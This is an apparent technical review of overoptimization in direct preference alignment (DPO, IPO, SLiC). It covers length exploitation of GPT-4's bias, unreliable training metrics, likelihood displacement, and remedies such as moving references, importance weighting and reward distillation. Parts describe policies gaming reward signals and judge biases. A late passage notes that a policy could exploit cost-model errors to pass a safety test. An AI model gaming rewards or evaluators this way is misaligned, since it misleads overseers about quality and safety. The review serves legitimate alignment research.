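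Another difficulty is that both formulas give zero at $d = 0$. Gao and colleagues made their data match by shifting every reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero. A win rate has a fixed zero, and the reference policy starts above it because it already wins some of its comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues include no constant for the starting win rate in the formula and do not mention subtracting that rate.

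For example, suppose the reference policy wins 30% of comparisons and the win rate peaks at 55% when the KL divergence is 20 nats. The table gives the KL divergence at which each version of the curve predicts the win rate will fall back to 30%.

| Formula | Fitted to the gain over 30% | Fitted to the raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| $d(a - b\log d)$ | 148 nats | 88 nats |
| $d(a - bd)$ | 80 nats | 56 nats |

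All four curves have the same peak. The raw version of the first formula is also wrong at small drift, where it predicts a win rate below 30% for any drift under about 0.9 nats and a win rate of zero for the reference policy itself. A fit to raw win rates may still match their rise and fall well over the range of the data, but its parameters would not mean what they meant for Gao and colleagues.

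These fits therefore fall short of the "scaling laws" in the paper's title. A language model scaling law usually lets researchers predict the result of a larger run from smaller ones. Gao and colleagues came fairly close to this. Their coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and they checked both formulas at KL values beyond those used for fitting. Rafailov and colleagues publish no coefficients or error values and test no predictions on new runs. With three model sizes, and only seven final win rates for each size and method, they could hardly have established how the coefficients change with size. They show that the same family of curves describes overoptimization with and without a separate reward model, but their fits can't be used to predict where a 70-billion-parameter model would peak.

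### Length

Response length is the most familiar feature that policies exploit. Park, Rafailov and colleagues had already studied this in DPO, using the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). In the TL;DR data, the chosen summaries are on average about 8% longer than the rejected ones, but the DPO-trained models wrote summaries about twice as long as those in the data.

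Their remedy subtracts a penalty for each token from the reward in the RLHF objective and then repeats the derivation of DPO. If $|y|$ is the length of a response and η the size of the penalty, the loss becomes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(u + \eta\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

When the chosen response is longer than the rejected one, the pair starts with a larger margin, so training on it changes the policy less. With η = 0.05, a chosen response that is 20 tokens longer starts with a margin of 1 instead of 0. The size of a training step depends on $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which falls from 0.50 to 0.27. If the chosen response is 20 tokens shorter, this value rises to 0.73.

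Length regularization worked well on Anthropic's dialogue data. Standard DPO with β = 0.1 reached its highest win rate within the first 10% of an epoch and did not improve over the rest of the two epochs. At that peak, its answers were almost twice as long as the fine-tuned model's. The length-regularized policy improved throughout and finished with a higher win rate than standard DPO, at less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues concluded that the early peak was probably due to longer answers, combined with GPT-4's bias toward length. They cite earlier work in which GPT-4's judgments of a set of models correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in the models' responses.

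The 2024 study makes length an unlikely general explanation. Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model on TL;DR with the same regularizer across the range of β. The regularizer shifted the curve of win rate against KL but did not remove the fall, and Rafailov and colleagues suspect it may even have made the fall worse. The regularized policies won more often after a correction for length, though for part of the range they had lower win rates than standard DPO. The earlier success came from different data and a single value of β, which may account for the disagreement. If GPT-4, the judge, prefers long answers and the policies were writing longer ones, the win rates fell despite that bias, and the true decline may be larger than the measured one.

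Rafailov and colleagues then measured how closely the policies' drift followed length. For each checkpoint, they sampled summaries of held-out posts and regressed $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is the implicit reward divided by β, on the number of tokens. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger models, and it explained more when β was large. They hypothesize that a policy relies more on the simplest features of the data when its capacity is limited, either by its size or by a large β that holds it close to the reference policy. Length could also explain a large share of the variation because little else about the policy had changed yet.

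Park and colleagues had found that length explained between 30% and 46% of the variance in implicit reward for the policy's own responses, but had little or no correlation with implicit reward for the responses in the preference dataset. A developer who checked the implicit reward only on the dataset would have missed its dependence on length.

### Accuracy, loss and likelihood

Developers usually monitor training with metrics that take very little compute. One is the accuracy of the implicit reward, or how often it ranks the chosen response above the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between this accuracy and the win rate for DPO and SLiC. They found a weak positive relationship for IPO, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and higher win rates. The relationship disappeared among models of the same size.

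The loss was no better a guide to the win rate. In ordinary language model training, a lower loss generally goes with a better model, and rising loss on held-out data is a standard sign of overfitting. Rafailov and colleagues also measured accuracy and loss on held-out prompts, so watching for that sign would not have caught the decline. A plausible reason is that both numbers are computed on responses from other sources, while the win rate is computed on the current policy's own responses. Sampling error in both measurements would also hide a modest relationship, so the result is stronger evidence against relying on accuracy and loss than against any connection between them and the win rate. In practice, finding the best checkpoint requires generating responses and having them judged.

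Several groups had worried about another number. During direct alignment, the probability of the chosen responses often goes down, along with that of the rejected ones. This looks like a failure, since the point of training is to make good responses more likely. Rafailov and colleagues argue that some decrease is to be expected. Supervised fine-tuning usually trains the reference policy to imitate the chosen responses, so those responses look roughly like samples from it, and their average implicit reward is then

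$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[\hat r_\theta(y_w)\big] \approx -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The right-hand side is zero at the start of training and becomes negative as soon as the policy changes, for better or worse. Suppose two responses are again equally likely under the reference policy, and the trained policy gives the better one a probability of 88%. The implicit reward is +0.57β for the better response and −1.43β for the other, so its average over samples from the reference policy is −0.43β, even though the policy has improved.

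The divergence in this formula runs in the opposite direction from the one in the RLHF objective, because it averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained policy's. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against its square root, they got the same hump-shaped curve. Policies improved as the chosen responses became less likely, up to a point, and then got worse. The researchers conclude that falling likelihood need not be a problem and may be necessary for improvement.

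Shi, Land and Locatelli (2024) reached a similar view in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They found that a slightly lower likelihood tends to make a model's output more diverse and help it generalize, while a higher likelihood goes with better recall of facts. Too much diversity is harmful, and they propose two warning signs that can be measured without a judge. One is falling entropy among the model's most probable next tokens, which means the model spreads probability less evenly among them. The other is a fall in the total probability of those tokens, as more of it goes to unlikely ones.

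### Other models and data

Nearly all of these results come from one family of models and one summarization dataset. As a check, Rafailov and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, on Anthropic's dataset of human-ranked conversations with an AI assistant. They again varied β and found similar overoptimization with DPO and SLiC, which makes it unlikely that the hump is specific to Pythia or to Reddit summaries. They did not test IPO this way, so the evidence for its better behaviour comes only from the Pythia runs.

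They tested nothing larger than 6.9 billion parameters because they lacked the computing power. Larger models held up better in their tests, but later work offers a little evidence that the problem persists at larger sizes, at least for DPO. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model on TL;DR for four epochs and report that DPO was less robust to overoptimization than their own loss. But 8 billion parameters is barely beyond the range of the 2024 study, and four epochs give a policy much longer to drift than one.

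## Why direct alignment degrades, and attempts to prevent it, 2024 to 2026

The win-rate curves show that direct alignment degrades, but not why. The null-space argument shows that bad minima exist, but they matter only if training moves towards them. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several accounts of what happens during training. Most include a remedy, and how well it works is some evidence for or against the account.

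### Where the probability goes

A language model has too many possible responses to list them all and check which ones gained probability, so Rafailov and colleagues built a toy problem small enough to do this. A policy starts at the root of a tree and chooses among three actions at each step. Two steps take it to one of nine leaves, and a third step ends the path. The policy is a small recurrent network that reads the actions so far much as a language model reads tokens. It first learned to imitate three demonstrated paths, then trained on a single preference between two of them, using DPO, IPO or SLiC.

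All three losses moved much of the probability to paths outside the preference pair, often to just a few of them. The pattern was similar at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. DPO's runs were noisy, and in one of them the preferred path kept much of its probability. Rafailov and colleagues take the noise as a sign that the loss has many solutions, but there were too few runs to rule out ordinary variation between random seeds.

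*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 100 seeds. On average, DPO and IPO again moved probability outside the pair. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which scores each response against a common reference point rather than against its partner, did not, so offline training does not always have this effect. The paper's count of unseen paths includes the third demonstration, which the network had already learned to imitate, so some of this probability is on familiar behaviour.

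Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) showed in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that a single comparison is enough to cause the problem. They considered data in which no response appears in more than one comparison. DPO's loss then approaches its lower limit whenever the rejected response's probability goes to zero and the chosen one's stays above zero, whether the chosen one's ends up at 90% or one in a million.

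They also worked out where the probability goes in a model that ignores word order, where a phrase's probability is the product of its words' probabilities. Suppose the model knows four words, equally likely at first, and trains on "very good film" as the chosen phrase and "very bad film" as the rejected one. The shared words cancel, so training only raises the score of "good" and lowers the score of "bad". Once each score has moved by 3, "good good good" has a probability of 75%, and the chosen phrase has fallen from 1.6% to 0.2%. This happens fastest when the two responses are nearly alike. Real language models do use word order, so the example shows a mechanism but not how strong it is in practice. The fall in the chosen response's probability is often called likelihood displacement, and Fisch and colleagues point to related findings by Razin and others.

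### Tokens as actions

Rafailov and colleagues offer a second explanation, which treats each token as an action. A language model computes next-token probabilities from raw scores called logits, and one can read these as Q-values divided by β, where a Q-value estimates the total reward that follows an action. Let $q(a)$ be the reward for adding token $a$ to a text plus the value of the longer text. The value of the text so far is then

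$$V = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{q(a)/\beta}$$

The sum covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens that never follow this text in the data. Each value also depends on the values of longer texts, so an error about an unseen token spreads back to the values of earlier tokens. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning call this bootstrapping from out-of-distribution actions.

$V$ is close to the average of $q$ under the reference policy when β is large, and close to the maximum of $q$ when β is small. Suppose the familiar tokens are all worth 0, but the model wrongly assigns a value of 1 to an unseen token that has a probability of 1% under the reference policy. $V$ should be 0, but it is 0.02 when β = 1, 0.54 when β = 0.1 and 0.95 when β = 0.01.

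This would explain why small values of β do more harm, and why a policy can rank the compared responses well but write poor ones. It is hard to test because some set of per-token rewards satisfies the equation for any policy, whether or not the policy has overoptimized. DPO also never calculates these values during training. Rafailov and colleagues present the account as an interpretation, without a separate experiment, and the other explanations also predict more harm when β is small.

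### A penalty that works only near the start

DPO is supposed to inherit RLHF's penalty on drift. Nguyen and colleagues argue that it does so only while the policy is close to the reference policy. Let $\rho = u/\beta$ be the margin without its factor of β. At the start of training $\rho$ is zero, and near zero the general loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(\beta\rho)\big] \approx g(0) + g'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\rho] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g''(0)\,\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]$$

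The second term rewards a larger margin, since $g'(0)$ is negative, and the third penalizes margins of either sign. If both responses in each pair come from the current policy, the gradient of the third term points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence, so the term penalizes drift. Offline data don't come from the current policy, so once the policy has moved, the third term restrains it only on responses that the reference policy tends to give.

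In the three-response example, the penalty is zero even for the policy that has drifted by 1.48 nats. The regularization fails here because of the same null-space problem.

The choice of $g$ also matters. IPO's loss is already quadratic, so the expansion is exact. SLiC's hinge loss is linear at zero, so its expansion has no quadratic term. For DPO, the approximation is $0.69 - u/2 + u^2/8$, where $u$ is the margin. It returns to 0.69 at a margin of 4, where the true loss is 0.02 and still falling. DPO therefore loses its penalty in two ways as training goes on, while IPO loses it in only one, which is consistent with IPO's milder overoptimization.

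Nguyen and colleagues checked the argument on a problem with four actions, where they could compute the true KL gradient. The gradient of the squared term pointed in nearly the same direction as the true gradient when β was large. As β fell, the angle between them grew, and at the smallest values they pointed in partly opposite directions.

Comparisons of online and offline training are relevant here because online methods keep drawing new pairs from the current policy. Nguyen and colleagues cite experiments by Tang and others in which neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained why offline methods did worse. They take this as support for the view that the penalty is responsible instead. The two explanations are hard to separate because the penalty fails precisely where the data no longer cover what the policy generates. Nguyen and colleagues also cite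 Song and others, who stress that online methods can enforce the KL penalty explicitly on fresh samples.

### Moving the reference policy

DPO's loss flattens as the margin grows. Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesize that this makes it hard to reverse a fall in the probabilities of both compared responses once it begins. To counter this, they update the reference policy during training. A hard update copies the current policy into the reference every τ steps, which resets all the margins to zero. A soft update blends a fraction α of the current policy's parameters into the reference at every step. They call the methods TR-DPO, TR-IPO and TR-KTO, after the trust regions used in optimization.

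In the tree experiment, both kinds of update reduced the probability of paths outside the pair. GPT-4 judged the hard-update versions against their standard counterparts on TL;DR summaries of 500 posts. Each cell in the table gives the hard-update version's percentage of wins, then losses.

| Pythia model | TR-DPO | TR-IPO | TR-KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion | 47.4 / 42.0 | 45.8 / 44.6 | 45.0 / 38.6 |
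| 6.9 billion | 49.4 / 41.0 | 52.5 / 38.2 | 50.8 / 35.8 |
| 12 billion | 42.0 / 45.6 | 47.4 / 38.2 | 50.8 / 34.2 |

With 500 comparisons, a gap of less than about 8 points could be due to chance. TR-DPO's gain at 6.9 billion parameters is only slightly larger than that, and there is no gain at 12 billion. Soft updates did worse than standard DPO at 6.9 billion.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested for overoptimization using the 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue data. They varied β and had GPT-4 score the responses for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. At low KL, the standard and updated methods scored about the same. At higher KL, the standard methods' scores declined sooner, while the updated methods reached a higher peak. At equal KL, TR-DPO gave higher probabilities to both chosen and rejected responses than DPO did, which suggests that less probability had shifted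 to other responses.

On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, hard updates raised DPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, from 18.2% to 27.7%. On the Instruct version, they raised it from 40.3% to 42.8%. The baseline scores come from an earlier paper whose setup Gorbatovski and colleagues replicated, so some of the difference may be due to factors other than hard updates.

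The method's update interval also needs tuning. It was 512 steps for Pythia and 32 for Llama 3. On the dialogue data, TR-KTO lost 88% of its comparisons with standard KTO when it updated every 64 steps, but won more than it lost when it updated every 512.

A moving reference adds no comparisons, so the null space stays the same size. If it does reduce overoptimization, the path training takes must matter as well as the set of minima. Hard updates also remove IPO's limit on the total margin, because each one restarts the margin's finite target. TR-IPO still clearly beat IPO at 6.9 billion parameters, which is hard to reconcile with the view that IPO's advantage comes from limiting the total margin.

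### Weighting the comparisons

Nguyen and colleagues try to restore the missing penalty without sampling new responses. They multiply each pair's loss by an importance weight, which is how much more likely the pair is under the current policy than under the reference policy:

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

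The weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the online loss if the pairs came from the reference policy and both policies can produce the same responses. A few pairs can have enormous weights, so Nguyen and colleagues cap $w$ at a constant ε. Their formula takes the maximum of $w$ and ε, which would set a floor, but the cap they describe in the text requires the minimum.

The weights seem to work largely by stopping training. In the three-response example, once the policy has cut the probability of each compared response from 40% to 10%, the weight shrinks its updates to 1/16 of their former size, but nothing pulls it back towards the reference policy. Nguyen and colleagues similarly describe the method as implicit early stopping, and they observed the average ratio falling throughout training.

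They tested the weighted version, IS-DPO, on TL;DR with Llama 3.2 3B. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a gold reward model both to label the pairs and to judge the results. With β = 0.01, the win rates of standard DPO and most of the remedies they tried peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. IS-DPO held its win rate or kept improving over two epochs, and its KL settled at about 30 nats.

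They also trained on dialogue and general instructions, for one epoch with β = 0.05. The baselines included length regularization, RPO and χPO. RPO adds a supervised loss on the chosen responses. χPO, by Huang and others, adds a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the probability ratio rather than its logarithm and so penalizes large increases much more heavily.

| Method | Dialogue: GPT-4 win rate (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0: win rate (%) | MT-Bench: score out of 10 |
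|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1 | 5.81 | 5.39 |
| RPO | 66.5 | 5.77 | 5.29 |
| Length-regularized DPO | 58.0 | 3.71 | 5.24 |
| χPO | 67.2 | 6.85 | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 74.0 | 6.33 | 5.44 |

χPO was the only rival that avoided overoptimization in the summarization test at β = 0.01, yet here it is below DPO on two of the three measures. Preventing a late decline and producing the best model are different goals, and a penalty strong enough for the first may hold back the second.

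*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024), which introduced RPO, reports better results for the method, finding that it reduced overoptimization in 7-billion-parameter models and beat DPO. In the three-response example, RPO's supervised term breaks the tie in favour of (0.5, 0.5, 0), the policy that CPL's regularizer also selects. The original SLiC also had a supervised term, which the version in the 2024 study lacked, so that study's SLiC curves are weak evidence about the method as first proposed.

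### Bringing back the reward model

Fisch and colleagues blame the preference labels, which say which response won but not by how much. They train an ordinary reward model $r$ first, then fit the policy so that its implicit rewards differ by the same amount as the explicit ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2)}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \hat r_\theta(y_1) + \hat r_\theta(y_2)\big)^2\Big]$$

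The reward model's scores are finite, so minimizing the loss no longer requires driving any response's probability to zero. The pairs need no human labels, and developers can score them all before training the policy. If the pairs cover every possible response, the loss has the same solution as RLHF. With fewer pairs, ties like those in the three-response example remain.

Fisch and colleagues break those ties by adding a penalty on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which in the example selects the reference policy, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). They derive the penalty from a pessimistic version of RLHF, in which the policy must do well under the least favourable of several plausible reward models.

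The main experiment used TL;DR, with an "oracle" reward model supplying the labels and the final scores. It had seven training sets of 30,000 pairs, in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. All the distilled policies beat DPO and IPO on the sets where the longer summary won half the time or less. These sets were harder because the oracle tends to score longer summaries higher. Distilling from an ensemble of five reward models generally worked best. Adding the KL penalty to DPO without distillation did not match the distilled policies, so the finite targets seem to have mattered more than breaking ties.

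Fisch and colleagues gave the ensemble an advantage by training its members on data with different length biases. A developer would need to know about a bias to do the same. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single reward model brought no gain. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no added bias, the ensemble-trained policy beat DPO in 49.7% of comparisons and lost 46.9%. Fisch and colleagues also used a validation set to choose checkpoints, which would hide a late decline. The results are therefore better evidence about biased labels than about overoptimization.

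These studies extend the range of models only a little. The largest model, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, appears in head-to-head comparisons but not in a curve of quality against KL, so its results don't show whether the 2024 curves hold at that size.

### The lab's later papers

Of the SCALAR Lab's later papers on language models, the closest to this problem is by Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. DPO treats a narrow preference and an overwhelming one alike. Asking people to rate the strength of each preference gives inconsistent numbers, so the method asks which of two preferences is stronger. The loss then subtracts the weaker pair's margin from the stronger pair's:

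$$-\log\sigma\big(u_{\text{strong}} - \text{clip}(u_{\text{weak}})\big)$$

If both margins are 2, ordinary DPO would update the stronger pair with a weight of 0.12, but this method uses 0.50. Training treats the weaker margin as a constant because the policy could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Early versions were unstable because the margins had no upper limit. Chittepu and colleagues clip them to a fixed range and compute them with a slowly updated copy of the policy.

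The labels come from the scores in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models rate responses. With Llama 3.2 3B, one version classified held-out preferences about 8 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline, and also beat a version of DPO that had the true score gaps. That version represented every preference equally, and gained accuracy on weak preferences but lost it on strong ones. Sampling pairs at random, which makes strong preferences appear more often, gave lower accuracy but tended to produce better generations. This may explain the 2024 finding that accuracy is a poor guide to win rate, since accuracy counts a trivial preference as much as an important one. The method is a limited remedy for overoptimization, because its loss still depends only on the compared responses and puts no upper limit on the stronger preference's margin.

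The lab's two safety papers address a different failure, in which a model becomes more helpful by becoming more harmful. Both build on Safe RLHF, which trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, then maximizes reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. They use online reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so neither fixes the degradation in direct alignment.

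Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical guarantee of the kind Niekum earlier sought for robots. Training uses a deliberately high estimate of the average cost. The algorithm then tests the trained policy on held-out prompts and releases it only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The probability of releasing a policy that exceeds the limit is at most a chosen δ, if the prompts in use resemble those in the test.

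With δ = 0.1, Chittepu and colleagues saw no failures in 30 trials. This is consistent with the guarantee, but 30 trials without a failure only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 10%. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials include no case of the test rejecting an unsafe policy. GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts and judged the method's more helpful than Safe RLHF's on 55 and less helpful on 30.

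Overoptimization can still happen through the cost model. The safety test scores new responses with the same cost model that training optimized against, so a policy that has learned to exploit that model's errors could pass. The cost limit is also uncertain, because Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on comparisons, which determine the differences between costs but not where zero lies. They leave out the extra terms that Safe RLHF uses to separate harmful from harmless responses.

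An average can also conceal rare disasters. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, therefore compare the whole distribution of costs with the reference policy's. Their ideal is first-order stochastic dominance, under which the trained policy is no more likely than the reference policy to exceed any given level of cost. If $Q(q)$ is the cost that a fraction $q$ of responses stay below, the constraint they optimize is

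$$\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\; Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\theta(q)\big)\, dq \;\geq\; \kappa$$

This is weaker than dominance because it counts improvements and ignores deteriorations. Suppose every response from the reference policy has a cost of 1, while 90% of the trained policy's responses have a cost of 0 and the rest have a cost of 5. The integral is 0.9, a large improvement, even though the cost of the worst responses has risen fivefold. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a good score on this measure does not guarantee dominance. Their weighted version can put most of the weight on the highest costs, and in this example the policy would fail a constraint on the worst 10% alone. They report less harmful responses than Safe RLHF, including on a benchmark unlike the training data, with competitive helpfulness.

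*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) groups both papers with SafeDPO, by Kim and others, which solves the Safe RLHF problem with supervised learning. SafeDPO brings safety constraints into direct alignment, where offline data has gaps about harm as well as quality.

### Present use

Besides Llama 3, OLMo was among the large projects that used DPO in 2024, according to Fisch and colleagues. DPO remains a standard option in open-source tools. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives code for running a noise-resistant form of DPO in TRL, a library for training language models, and covers TR-DPO as a way to keep the reference policy from becoming outdated. Library support means developers can easily use these methods, but it doesn't show how many frontier models depend on them.
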